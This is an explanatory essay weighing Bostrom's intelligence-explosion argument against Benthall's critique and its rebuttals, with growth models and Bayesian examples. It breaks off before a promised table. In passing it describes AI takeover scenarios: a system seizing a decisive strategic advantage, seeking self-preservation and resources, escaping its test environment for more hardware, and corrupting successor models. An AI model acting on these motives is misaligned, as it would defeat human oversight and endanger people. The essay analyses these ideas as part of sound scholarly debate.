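# Critiques of the intelligence-explosion argument, and the case for turning to policy on data instead

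## What is the intelligence-explosion argument, and which steps do critics deny?

An intelligence explosion is a rapidly accelerating rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI), caused by AI systems improving AI. Proponents usually argue that once machines can do AI research about as well as people, they will build better machines, which will do the research better still. This loop, called recursive self-improvement, might lead within years, or even days, to superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Many who accept the argument add that a superintelligence with badly specified goals could destroy humanity.

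Until recently, the argument was speculation about machines that nobody knew how to build. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of the self-improvement loop, notes that AI has already found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, helped to write the code of new AI systems and run experiments to improve them. Critics have attacked almost every part of the reasoning, and some, including the researcher Sebastian Benthall, conclude that attention should turn to data policy instead.

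### Good's paragraph

The argument begins with the British statistician Irving John Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

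Good called this machine the last invention that humans need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote the line tend to leave out this condition, which the filmmaker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Good later lost his optimism. In a biographical note from 1998, he suspected that "extinction" should replace "survival" in his opening sentence, because international competition would keep people from stopping the machines.

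Good's paragraph relies heavily on his assertion that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He writes of "even better machines" but doesn't specify how much better they would be. Suppose each improvement is half the size of the one before, so that the gains run 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Every machine is better than its predecessor and the sequence never ends, but the total gain never reaches 2. Good also doesn't say how long each machine would take to design the next. If each took a decade, the process would hardly be an explosion.

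### Bostrom's equation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, tried to supply what Good had left out. He asked how long a machine that matches humans will take to become radically superintelligent, and he called this transition the takeoff. He set aside the separate question of when machines will match humans, so someone may think human-level AI is a century away and still expect the takeoff to last a weekend.

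Bostrom defines a slow takeoff as one that lasts decades or centuries, which would give governments time to try different approaches, train experts and negotiate treaties. A moderate takeoff lasts months or years, so governments could use existing institutions but would not have time to build new ones. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, and humanity's fate would depend on preparations it had already made. The speed also affects who ends up in charge. Bostrom found that the runner-up in past technology races typically trailed by a few months to a few years. A project with a fast takeoff would therefore almost certainly complete it before any rival's takeoff began, and might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for complete world domination.

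To think about the length he wrote down a schematic equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort, weighted by its quality, that people or machines apply to making a system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort a given gain in intelligence requires, so the equation is true by definition. Bostrom himself calls it "merely qualitative" until someone says how to measure its terms. His argument depends on his claims about how the two quantities will behave once a machine reaches roughly human level.

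Bostrom thinks recalcitrance may well be low at that point, though he is least sure of this for algorithms. A single missing insight might be holding everything up, and finding it could take a machine from below human level to far above it in one jump. Or a system's general reasoning might improve for years with no visible effect, because its specialised routines still give better answers, and performance would then rise sharply once the general reasoning overtook them. Bostrom also borrows a point from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. On a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, a village idiot and Einstein are close together, however far apart they seem to people, and an AI moving slowly up that scale could pass both within about a month.

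Content, meaning what a system knows rather than how it thinks, looked easier to improve. Bostrom imagined a machine that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old and at the speed of TextRunner, a research program that extracted information from 500 million web pages. It could master the Library of Congress within a few weeks. Hardware looked easier to improve too, because twice the money buys twice as many computers, which can run twice as many copies of the program. If software first reached human level on a personal computer, a million dollars could buy a thousand or more times as much hardware to run it. Bostrom calls such untapped reserves "overhang".

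These are possibilities, not estimates, and the overhangs look weaker now than they did in 2014. A commenter on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 6* (2014), an online reading guide to this chapter of the book, asked why a machine that could read at great speed would not have read most of the internet before it reached human level. That is roughly what happened. Developers trained language models on enormous quantities of web text from the beginning, using costly clusters of chips, so both the text and the hardware were already in use before the machines became clever. Bostrom had allowed for part of this, conceding that the first human-level system might come from a large project whose supercomputers nobody could cheaply multiply.

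### Crossover

Bostrom holds that a fast takeoff could still occur if recalcitrance stayed constant or even rose somewhat, provided that effort grew quickly enough. A machine near human level will attract money and researchers, so outside effort should rise. After a later point, the crossover, the system drives most of its own improvement, so any gain in capability also increases the effort behind the next one.

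Bostrom considers a simple case in which all the effort comes from the system itself, so optimization power equals the system's intelligence, I. If recalcitrance is a constant k, the equation becomes dI/dt = I/k, and the solution is exponential growth, I = A·e^(t/k). Intelligence then doubles at regular intervals, which are longer when k is larger.

His more dramatic case starts from a constant outside effort, c, that doubles the system's capability every 18 months. For steady effort to yield steady doubling, recalcitrance must be falling as 1/I, since only then does dI/dt = cI. Now add the system's own effort, and place the crossover where that effort equals c. The equation becomes

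dI/dt = (c + I)·I

and growth runs away. The next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18. Capability has grown a thousandfold shortly before month 18, and at month 18 the formula gives infinity. The entire climb, in other words, takes no longer than one doubling used to. Hardly anyone expects a real system to do this, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats the infinity as a sign that some unmodelled limit must take over first. A curve of this kind could still describe a large part of the rise before it fails.

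This case depends on recalcitrance continuing to fall as 1/I after the machine takes over the work. Bostrom offers it only as an illustration, and later growth models test that assumption. He concludes only that a fast or moderate takeoff looks more likely than a slow one, which he says "cannot be excluded".

### How speed becomes danger

To conclude that a rapidly improving machine would be dangerous, the argument also needs premises about the machine's goals. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence with misaligned goals would pursue them with great skill and have no tendency to adopt better ones. According to his instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and acquiring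 resources, because these help achieve almost any final goal.

In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, Miles Brundage (2015) repeats an example from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong. A machine told to keep people "safe and happy" might entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips. With a slow takeoff, people might catch such a mistake in a weaker system and learn from it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* observes that larger jumps in capability from one model to the next would remove that opportunity, and a single misaligned system in the chain could deliberately corrupt all its successors.

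*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map from a seminar at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, divides the case into two claims in its central thesis. The first is that an intelligence explosion is a serious possibility, and the second is that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome if one occurs. A critic can reject either claim without rejecting the other.

### Grace's ten steps

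The half about takeoff is harder to assess than it looks, because Bostrom spreads it over a long chapter full of qualifications. Katja Grace, a researcher who ran an online reading group on the book, laid it out in ten steps. In short form:

1. Growth in intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance, by definition.
2. Recalcitrance will probably fall or hold steady when AI reaches human level.
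3. Optimization power will increase after AI reaches human level.
4. The ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance will stay about as high for a while before crossover.
5. Either a high ratio before crossover produces explosive growth, or crossover is close.
6. Human-level AI will therefore reach crossover within minutes to years.
7. After crossover, optimization power will climb ever faster as the AI's own capacity grows.
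8. Recalcitrance will not grow much between crossover and superintelligence.
9. AI at crossover will therefore reach superintelligence within minutes to years.
10. Human-level AI will therefore probably become superintelligent within minutes to years.

Grace wrote that she did not think the argument holds, and she called step 5 "the most controversial point". Step 5 is controversial because it has to get from brisk progress to an explosion, which is far more unusual. Steps 1 to 4 establish, at best, that progress will be brisk around human level, and many technologies have had brisk progress and heavy investment without exploding.

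Her own example is Google. Suppose the company makes its search engine 10% faster to use. Its employees spend perhaps a couple of minutes a day searching, or 0.5% of their working hours, so the improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times as fast. For this feedback to have a large effect, Google's products would have to supply nearly everything its engineers need for their work. An AI project at crossover would have to be in that position.

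The economist Robin Hanson doubts that any single project could produce an intelligence explosion. In a passage that Brundage quotes, he says that intelligence is just a name for being good at many mental tasks by having many good modules, so "there's no one place to improve it". Grace also looked for evidence that extra effort speeds up research at all. She chose renewable energy before she knew the results, and found that government funding surged in the early 1980s while measures of technical progress continued in surprisingly straight lines. A defender of Bostrom might reply that other technologies could behave differently, and Grace presented the case as a single example that she had not studied closely.

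Step 8 deserves at least as much suspicion as step 5. Grace could not cite a page of Bostrom's chapter for it, and she warned that some of her steps are unstated assumptions that the argument seems to rely on. If each advance past crossover is sufficiently harder than the last, the machine's growing effort will not speed up progress, which is similar to the problem with Good's version in the halving series.

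### What a critic may be claiming

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) sorts the published critiques largely by the reasons they give, such as doubtful growth assumptions, bottlenecks in computing power or knowledge, and limits on what self-improvement can do. Sorting them by conclusion is more useful for deciding what to do about AI. A critic may conclude that self-improvement cannot reach superintelligence, that it will be too slow to matter, or that the serious dangers lie elsewhere. None of these conclusions implies the others.

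One criticism is that self-improvement cannot reach superintelligence. In 2015 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio offered an informed guess, in remarks that Brundage reproduces, that AI research might hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity. He thought human intelligence may face the same wall, which could explain why whales and elephants are not superintelligent despite their bigger brains. Even if he was right, AI might still improve quickly until it reached the wall. A loop that lifted machines to the level of the best human experts within a year and then stopped would matter enormously. The wall would not make the machines safe, either. One commenter in Grace's reading group imagined a military AI that protects itself with a huge bomb on a tripwire, which would need far less than a thousand times human intelligence.

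Critics who say self-improvement will be too slow to matter need not claim that it has a ceiling. Hanson's objection, for example, is to the idea that one project could outrun the world. It leaves open that the world as a whole reaches superintelligence over many decades, which would give people time to intervene. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) counts the "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument" among the three key arguments against existential risk from AI, and that argument is strongest if takeoff is slow. But a slow takeoff would not by itself correct a machine's misaligned goals, and the chance to intervene is worth little if nobody takes it. Superintelligence could therefore still be the most serious danger of all, even if critics are right about the pace.

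A person can doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen and still worry about self-improvement. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion. But he counts the possible speedups among the biggest issues in AI, and he wants a moratorium on superintelligence.

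The remaining claim is that the serious dangers lie elsewhere, which could be true even if everything in Bostrom's chapter on takeoff is right. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* takes a rapid explosion seriously and argues that an aligned superintelligence, one with the goals people intended, would solve only some of the resulting problems. The paper's proposals would tackle extreme concentration of power beforehand, through institutions and policies. Someone who thought alignment was easy could accept a takeoff of days and still worry mainly about who owns the data centres.

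Doubts about self-improvement are not enough to justify turning to policy on data. If self-improvement stalls, one route to catastrophe closes, but several of the writers surveyed in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* insist that there are many separate routes. The claim that the remaining danger lies in the control of data needs its own argument.

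## How does Benthall argue that an AI cannot make itself superintelligent?

Benthall's central idea in *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2015) is that a machine can rewrite its own code as often as it likes without learning anything new about the world. To predict the world much better, he argues, it will eventually need more data or faster hardware, and both have to come from outside it. If he is right, the people who control data and hardware may do more to determine the future of AI than the people who design its algorithms.

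Benthall wrote the paper while at the University of California, Berkeley's School of Information. It carries a 2015 copyright notice, and he released it as a preprint in 2017. He announced the preprint in a forum post of the same title, *Don’t Fear the Reaper*, where he warned that the argument was more than a year old and might be dated. He now works at New York University's Information Law Institute, where he applies computational economics to data protection and AI governance.

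### Nine propositions

Bostrom spread his case over a whole book, so Benthall first restates it as numbered propositions, seven at the start and two more later.

Three of the propositions concern the growth of intelligence. Proposition 3 is Bostrom's equation for it. Proposition 4 is that a system working on its own intelligence will apply more optimization power as it gets smarter, so growth will accelerate rapidly if recalcitrance is low enough. Proposition 7 is that recalcitrance is likely to be lower for machines than for humans because of the physical properties of computers.

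According to propositions 5 and 6, any intelligent system will have or develop the goal of becoming more intelligent, and the machine's goals are unlikely to match human values. Benthall derives the first claim from Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis.

Propositions 1, 2 and 8 explain how growth in intelligence leads to power. A system that is intelligent enough relative to its rivals, which may be people, governments, emulated brains or other computers, will have a decisive strategic advantage and determine the fate of the world. An intelligence explosion is likely to give a system that advantage. Proposition 8 is that exponential growth in intelligence amounts to such an explosion. Bostrom doesn't state Proposition 8, but Benthall thinks he is implicitly committed to it.

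Proposition 9, which Benthall adds himself and calls a conjecture, is that becoming more intelligent in a domain consists partly of becoming better at making predictions in that domain. Most of the paper's argument depends on this proposition.

Benthall provisionally accepts much of Bostrom's case, including that a sufficiently intelligent system would control the world and that exponential growth would be enough to get it there. The second concession is generous, since a quantity that doubles once a century also grows exponentially. He leaves misaligned goals and the physical advantages of computers to future work. He doesn't dispute that a machine would aim to improve itself, but points out that it must also be able to do so quickly, and asks whether recalcitrance is low enough for that.

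### Constant and rising recalcitrance

Benthall wishes Bostrom had given units for intelligence, optimization power and recalcitrance, but still finds the equation useful for making intuitions explicit and uses it to compare two cases.

In the first case, recalcitrance stays at a constant value, k. The system contributes effort in proportion to its own intelligence, aI, and outsiders such as a team of researchers contribute a fixed amount, b. The equation becomes

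dI/dt = (aI + b)/k

and its solution is exponential growth:

I = (I₀ + b/a)·e^(at/k) − b/a

where I₀ is the intelligence at the start. Benthall identifies this curve with the intelligence explosion that gives Bostrom's argument its momentum.

In the second case, recalcitrance rises in a straight line with intelligence, as cI + d:

dI/dt = (aI + b)/(cI + d)

If c is zero, this is the first model again. If c is positive, b and d matter less as I grows, and the rate approaches a/c (from below if ad is greater than bc, as in the example that follows). A machine that becomes twice as intelligent puts in about twice as much effort, but each further gain is also about twice as hard, so it improves no faster than before. Growth becomes linear, so the machine gains about the same amount each year and its intelligence never explodes.

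We can compare the two systems by starting both at I = 1 with a = b = 1. Recalcitrance stays at 10 in the first system and equals I + 9 in the second, so it starts at 10 in both. Each system therefore starts by gaining 0.2 per unit of time.

| Time | I, with recalcitrance fixed at 10 | I, with recalcitrance equal to I + 9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 13.8 | 8.5 |
| 50 | 296 | 29 |
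| 100 | 44,052 | 72 |

At time 10 the two systems are close, and someone who stopped measuring then might not guess that they follow different laws. By time 50 the first is ten times as intelligent as the second. The first now doubles about every 7 units of time. The second needs about 35 units for its next doubling and 64 for the one after that, and it won't reach 296 until about time 335. It never gains more than 1 per unit of time, however intelligent it becomes.

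Benthall suggests that recalcitrance could rise because improvements may differ greatly in how hard they are to find. A system would find the easy ones first, then have to search longer and longer for the rest. He doesn't claim to have shown that this will happen to AI. At this stage, he argues that the same equation can yield an explosion or steady growth, so anyone who predicts an explosion needs to know how recalcitrance behaves.

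Benthall also overstates his case when he writes that Bostrom does not mention that recalcitrance might rise with intelligence. According to *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom expects diminishing returns from using public health, diet and drugs to raise human intelligence, and eventually from emulations of human brains too. He finds recalcitrance hard to judge for AI algorithms.

### Why prediction?

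Benthall doubts that anyone can judge the recalcitrance of intelligence in general, because "intelligence" is too vague. Bostrom defines superintelligence as excelling in virtually all domains of interest, but to undergo an intelligence explosion, a machine would only need to be good at the tasks involved in making itself more intelligent. If those tasks are narrow and well understood, researchers can use statistics and computer science to learn something about how far a machine could improve at them, with less speculation.

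Benthall looks for candidates in two of Bostrom's lists. One covers "cognitive superpowers", the abilities that would speed up a takeoff: amplifying intelligence, strategizing, manipulating people, hacking, researching technology and producing wealth. The other covers the intermediate aims that agents with many different goals would share, which are preserving themselves, keeping their goals intact, enhancing their cognition, perfecting technology and acquiring resources. Two of the abilities, amplifying intelligence and researching technology, are much the same as two of the aims, enhancing cognition and perfecting technology. Benthall describes the danger of an explosion as the danger that a system will confuse its power with its motives and use its intelligence mainly to get more intelligence.

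He settles on prediction as the task. Hacking depends partly on predicting how a computer network will respond, and manipulation depends partly on predicting how people will. Prediction is useful for many goals, which is one reason researchers have studied it so thoroughly. Proposition 9 also applies to self-improvement. For example, a machine choosing between two changes to its own code has to predict which will work better.

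Benthall infers that if prediction is highly recalcitrant, there will be no autonomous intelligence explosion. "Autonomous" limits the conclusion to what a machine can achieve by modifying itself. Benthall treats prediction as a bottleneck. A machine might become much better at other things, but if its predictions stopped improving, an essential part of its intelligence would stop improving too.

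### Bayes' rule

To say how far prediction can improve, Benthall needs a standard for doing it well. He takes intelligence at prediction to be the ability to make good predictions about the world by valid inference from data, and he represents valid inference with Bayes' rule. This is a formula for how much an agent should change its mind when it sees new evidence:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

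H is a hypothesis and D is the data. The prior, P(H), is the probability the agent gives the hypothesis before seeing the data. The likelihood, P(D|H), is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. P(D) is the overall probability of the data, which the agent finds by multiplying the likelihood by the prior for each hypothesis under consideration and adding the results. The posterior, P(H|D), is the probability the agent should give the hypothesis after seeing the data.

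Suppose an agent watches someone toss a coin. The coin may be ordinary or it may have heads on both sides, and the agent gives the two-headed coin a prior of 1%. The first five tosses all come up heads. A two-headed coin would be certain to do this, and an ordinary coin would do it 1 time in 32, so the posterior for the two-headed coin is

(1 × 0.01) / (1 × 0.01 + 1/32 × 0.99) ≈ 0.24

The agent should now think there is a 24% chance that the coin has two heads. Its probability of heads on the next toss should rise from 50.5% to about 62%.

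Benthall acknowledges that statisticians might reasonably object to this as a general account of prediction. In some tasks, for instance, the exact probabilities matter less than which hypothesis is most probable. He sets such objections aside to convey the intuition, and his analysis applies only to the extent that the Bayesian formula describes prediction accurately.

### Four ways to predict better

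Within this model, Benthall finds four ways for a machine to improve its predictions. It can compute the formula more accurately, compute it faster, start from a better prior or get better data. For each, he asks how much the machine could improve by modifying itself.

**Accuracy.** Many widely used statistical algorithms only approximate Bayes' rule, so a machine could inspect its own algorithm and fix errors in the approximation. But once the agent with the coin has computed the correct posterior, about 24% given its prior and five heads, it has no errors left to remove, so recalcitrance is infinite at that limit. There may still be plenty of room for improvement before a machine reaches it.

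A machine could also try to become faster by experimenting with new algorithms and keeping those that it can prove are faster or that do better on benchmark tests. A faster agent would reach the same 24% sooner and could consider more coins in a day. But the hardware has a maximum speed. Once the software uses its chips as well as any software could, recalcitrance is again infinite, and the machine can only go faster with more or better chips.

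**The prior.** A second agent that began by giving the two-headed coin a 50% chance would have a posterior of 97% after the same five heads. If the coin does have two heads, the second agent is predicting much better than the first, even though both did the same calculation on the same data. An agent that began at 0% would do worse than either, because zero multiplied by any likelihood is zero, so its posterior would stay at zero after any number of heads. In Benthall's terms, a prior is better when it gives more probability to the process that generates the data, or to processes close to it.

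Benthall argues that an agent cannot modify its own prior intelligently, because in the Bayesian model the prior contains whatever bias the agent didn't learn from data. If the first agent had seen evidence that two-headed coins were common, it could properly raise its estimate, but that would be an ordinary update under Bayes' rule. Without such evidence, a move from 1% to 50% is a guess, and it would make the agent's predictions worse if the coin were ordinary. Benthall concludes that having the correct prior is a matter of luck. He therefore counts the recalcitrance of the prior as infinite from the beginning, whereas a machine can improve its accuracy and speed until it reaches the limit.

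**Data.** Five more heads in a row would raise the first agent's confidence that the coin has two heads from 24% to 91%. Further thought about the original five tosses could not have done this. Benthall sets no upper bound on how much better data can improve prediction, but he stresses that better data is not the same as more data. Data are better when they are informative about the process that generated them. Suppose that the coin is ordinary, and that the agent relies on someone who reports only the heads. After ten such reports, an agent that took them for a complete record would be 91% sure that the coin had two heads. Its calculation would be correct, but its predictions would be worse than when it started.

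Benthall argues that a machine can't get better data purely by changing itself, because it has to interact with whatever it is trying to predict. To learn more about a coin, for example, it needs someone to toss the coin again. How hard it is to get better data depends on the machine's surroundings, so Benthall lists the recalcitrance of data as unknown.

### From prediction to policy

If the analysis is right, a machine that kept improving its own algorithms would eventually need faster hardware or better data to predict any better. Benthall does not show that either is hard to get. He returns to the second growth model and argues only that if each further improvement in hardware or data is harder to find than the last, recalcitrance will rise with intelligence, and the probability of an explosion may be negligible.

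The paper's subtitle is "Refuting Bostrom's Superintelligence Argument", and in the abstract Benthall rejects the possibility that a self-modifying machine will destroy humanity. He is more cautious by the end, calling his case "not a decisive argument" against the possibility of an intelligence explosion. He still thinks it is strong enough to suggest that people who worry about the ethics of AI should focus elsewhere.

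AI systems may well keep making themselves more intelligent, but without an explosion, one system is less likely to far surpass all the others. Benthall therefore thinks the best model of the future is many systems competing for cognitive resources, rather than a single agent controlling everything.

If data and hardware limit an AI's growth, then AI researchers, who mostly work on algorithms, may not be in the best position to reduce the risks. Benthall suggests that regulators who control the use of general-purpose computing hardware and data storage may matter more to the future of AI than the people who design its algorithms. He doesn't propose a particular rule or say which regulators he has in mind. In the forum post *Don't Fear the Reaper*, he left out hardware and wrote that, to the extent that AI risk is a problem, attention should shift from AI theory to how society organises the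 collection and retention of data.

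## Does Benthall's argument hold up against the replies?

Benthall's argument doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. It gives good reason to think that a machine that changes only its own code will eventually stop getting better at prediction, but it gives no reason to think this will happen before the machine is far more capable than any human.

Several people raised this objection under Benthall's post on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI risk. One of them credited the main objections to two users, jimrandomh and dogiv.

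### How far away is the limit?

One commenter replied that Benthall had shown only that better algorithms can't improve a machine beyond some limit, not that the barriers to algorithmic self-improvement are too high for an explosion, as Benthall had claimed. The commenter wrote that almost everyone already accepts such a limit, and that the controversy is about what happens near human level.

I think this criticism is correct, and it is easy to find the place where the argument goes wrong. In his summary of the four factors, Benthall lists the recalcitrance of accuracy and speed as infinite "at limit". When he draws his conclusion, he calls the recalcitrance of prediction "prohibitively high" and leaves out the limit. But recalcitrance can be infinite at a limit and low almost everywhere below it. Suppose, for example, that it equals

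k / (1 − I/M)

where M is the highest intelligence the machine could ever reach, and suppose that M is a million times the machine's starting level. When the machine has become ten thousand times as intelligent as it was, recalcitrance has risen by only 1%. It doesn't double until the machine is halfway to the limit. If effort is proportional to intelligence, the machine's growth follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly exponential for most of the climb and then levels off. Another commenter observed that mould in a fridge and a nuclear explosion both follow curves like this, and that the difference between them is one of scale.

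Nobody knows how high M is, but it would be surprising if it were close to human level. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that better software could probably raise effective compute (the computation available, adjusted for how efficiently software uses it) about a trillionfold. That wouldn't make a machine a trillion times as intelligent, and the estimate doesn't cover how hard the gains would be to find, but it suggests a lot of room for improvement. A commenter argued for the same conclusion by pointing out that the mathematician John von Neumann's brain ran on about as much power as a lightbulb, and that a machine as smart as a thousand von Neumanns could probably work out how to get more than a thousand lightbulbs' worth of power.

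A commenter named Turchin gave a less convincing estimate, counting around 30 ways for a machine to improve itself and expecting almost all of them to level off. If each gave a fivefold gain and the gains multiplied, the total gain would be a factor of about 10²¹. But many of the gains might not multiply, since a new architecture, for instance, could make years of improvements to the old code useless. Still, Turchin thought a thousandfold gain would already be dangerous, and five fully independent fivefold gains would be enough to reach it.

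### Nobody can compute Bayes' rule exactly

Benthall's account of prediction makes the limit look closer than it is. One commenter pointed out that if reasoning were just Bayes' rule applied repeatedly, people would differ in intelligence only because some think faster or have more data. The commenter thought the real skill was finding good approximations when data and memory are scarce.

The agent with the coin had only two hypotheses to consider. An engineer who wants to know which of 100 components in a power grid have failed has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, because each component is either working or broken. A computer that checked a billion billion of these combinations every second would need about 40,000 years to perform a single exact update. The engineer instead starts with the component that was struck by lightning. Good reasoners know which hypotheses are worth checking, and they notice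 when a problem's structure allows a shortcut. A machine could keep getting better at both for a very long time before it came close to the exact answer.

Benthall's argument would be much stronger for an agent with logical omniscience, which means it already knows everything its beliefs imply. If you taught such an agent the rules of chess, it would know the best move in every position before playing a game. It would have no errors to fix and no calculations to speed up, so it could improve its predictions only by getting more data.

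Benthall allows that real machines could become more accurate and faster, but he treats a machine as if it will soon run out of such improvements. That would be true only if the machine were already close to logically omniscient, and no real machine is. Much of what a machine would need to work out to improve itself is mathematics, such as whether one algorithm always gives the same answers as another in fewer steps. It could work this out by computation, without collecting any data about the world.

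His claim that an agent can't intelligently change its own prior also depends on logical omniscience. Suppose an agent gives some theory a prior of 10%, and later proves that the theory contradicts itself. It should lower the 10% to zero and divide it among the remaining theories. The agent has improved its prior, and it has seen no new data. (A logically omniscient agent would have noticed the contradiction at the start.)

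A machine can also learn good priors from experience, as the commenter who wrote about approximations pointed out. Suppose the agent with the coin first examines a thousand coins from the same bag and finds that 400 of them have two heads. It should then give the next coin a 40% chance of having two heads, instead of 1%, and after five heads in a row it should be about 96% sure, instead of 24%. Benthall would call this an ordinary update on data, and fairly so, but then most of what people would call improving a prior falls under data, where he lists recalcitrance as unknown. The infinite recalcitrance applies only to the bias a machine had before it learned anything.

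Some writers would abandon the Bayesian picture. *Against strong bayesianism*, another forum essay, argues that it isn't a very useful framework for thinking about human reasoning or general AI. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *bayes a kinda sorta masterpost*, argues that nobody can feasibly even write down most practical problems in the form Bayes' rule requires. We can answer Benthall without going this far, because even if Bayes' rule is the right ideal, a machine could be much better than humans and still fall far short of it.

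### Evidence from human experts

The replies so far show that there could be plenty of room above human level. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, looked for evidence that there is. The paper, published in *Physica Scripta* in 2017, lists Benthall among those who doubt that growth would be explosive. Sotala also posted its abstract under Benthall's forum post and described the paper as essentially the opposite argument.

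Sotala accepts that prediction has limits. Small errors in measuring today's weather grow into large errors in next month's forecast, and a bigger computer can't remove them without more observations. Benthall makes much the same point about data. Sotala's question is whether humans are anywhere near these limits.

AI research had no precise theory of how a mind acquires abilities, so Sotala turned to research on human experts. Experts seem to rely on mental representations, which are stored patterns they use to judge what matters in a situation. An experienced firefighter recognises a typical garage fire and knows at once what to do. In an unfamiliar rescue, the firefighter imagines attaching a harness in different places and predicts which would hurt the victim. People build these representations through practice and feedback. Weather forecasters and chess masters get good feedback and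 become good at their jobs, while intelligence analysts often never learn whether they were right and tend to perform poorly. This partly supports Benthall, because a machine sealed off from the world would get no feedback from it.

Sotala then considers how a machine could improve on two parts of human expertise, mental simulation and pattern recognition. People's mental simulations usually involve only about three causal factors and six steps, perhaps because working memory is small. Computer models can already include thousands of variables, but combining many different kinds of knowledge in one simulation would be much harder.

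The best evidence here comes from a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which people estimated the probability of events such as Greece leaving the European Union. The best participants, known as superforecasters, predicted events more accurately than professional intelligence analysts with access to classified information. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing scores 0.5, the superforecasters scored 0.25 in the first year, against 0.37 for the other participants. Their forecasts 300 days ahead were more accurate than the others' forecasts 100 days ahead.

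This result counts against Benthall's argument, because the analysts had better data but made worse predictions. The superforecasters did collect some data. One of them, asked whether investigators would find polonium in Yasser Arafat's remains, began by reading about whether it could still be detected after so many years. But they mainly made better use of information that was available to everybody. People can become much better at prediction without better data, but it is harder to say how much further a machine could go.

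For pattern recognition, Sotala's examples include software that used people's Facebook "likes" to judge their personalities slightly more accurately than their friends did. A machine might also learn faster than people do from the same data, just as some people learn faster than others. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed more than 5,000 exceptionally talented people over several decades. Among participants in the top 1% of ability, 3.8% of the lowest quarter had earned patents, compared with 7.5% of the highest quarter. In a group selected from the top 1 in 10,000, 19% had.

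If extra intelligence stopped being useful near the top of the human range, we would expect these differences to shrink, and they don't. But this is weak evidence about machines, because research careers are competitive, and someone who is only slightly better may get the job, the funding and eventually the patents.

I find Sotala's argument from biology more persuasive. Human brains have to fit through the birth canal, they can't use too much energy, and their neurons send signals slowly. These limits are unrelated to how useful more intelligence would be, so it would be a strange coincidence if the benefits ran out at exactly the level of intelligence they allow.

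Sotala also doubts that a machine would have to learn slowly by interacting with the world. Chess players improve by studying old games, guessing the grandmaster's next move and then checking their guess. A machine could do something similar with the many human conversations recorded online. Physics would probably require new experiments, but a machine could learn a great deal of mathematics and software security without them.

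Sotala concludes that a takeover within days or weeks remains "within the range of plausibility". Sotala couldn't find a practical lower limit on how long the process would take, but that doesn't make a short time likely. The paper makes a good case that machines could far surpass humans, but a much weaker one that they could do so quickly.

### Hardware and data from outside

Benthall's conclusion is about what a machine can achieve by "self-modification alone", but Bostrom's machine isn't limited to that. Bostrom expects almost any agent to seek resources, so the machine would have a motive to get the things Benthall says it would need.

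In a comment that Sotala copied from Reddit, someone suggested that the machine might not have to improve much with its original hardware and data, only enough to escape from its test environment and connect to more of both. Another Reddit user had thought everyone already assumed that a dangerous machine would need outside resources.

Benthall answers that hardware and data may themselves get harder to find, but he gives no evidence that they would. A machine that earns money with its first thousand chips might get the next thousand more easily. The physical limits on hardware also seem distant. Forethought estimates that the world could increase chip production about 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth. Practical obstacles may be much more serious, though some of the LessWrong commenters doubted that governments could enforce limits on computing equipment.

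### Does rising recalcitrance prevent an explosion?

Benthall's more general argument is that rising recalcitrance can turn explosive growth into steady growth. This doesn't depend on Bayes' rule, so it could be right even if his analysis of prediction is wrong. He considers only the case where recalcitrance rises in a straight line, but we can easily check others. Suppose that effort is aI and recalcitrance is kI^p, so that a larger p means that improvements get harder more quickly. Then

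dI/dt = (a/k)·I^(1−p)

and, if p isn't zero, the solution is

I = (I₀^p + p·a·t/k)^(1/p)

If p is positive, intelligence eventually grows in proportion to t^(1/p). Growth is linear when p is 1, quadratic when p is 0.5, and exponential only when p is exactly zero. When p is negative, the formula reaches infinity in finite time, as in Bostrom's most dramatic case, where p is −1. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* finds the same pattern with a general growth equation whose exponent corresponds to 1 − p.

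So Benthall could have claimed more than he did, because any positive p rules out exponential growth in the long run. One of his critics on LessWrong wrote that Benthall's argument would need recalcitrance to rise at least linearly with intelligence. This is also right if an explosion means growth that keeps accelerating, because when p is between 0 and 1, growth is slower than exponential but still accelerates.

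The difference matters a lot in practice. The next table shows how long a machine would take to reach various multiples of its starting intelligence. One unit of time is how long the machine would take to double its intelligence at its initial pace.

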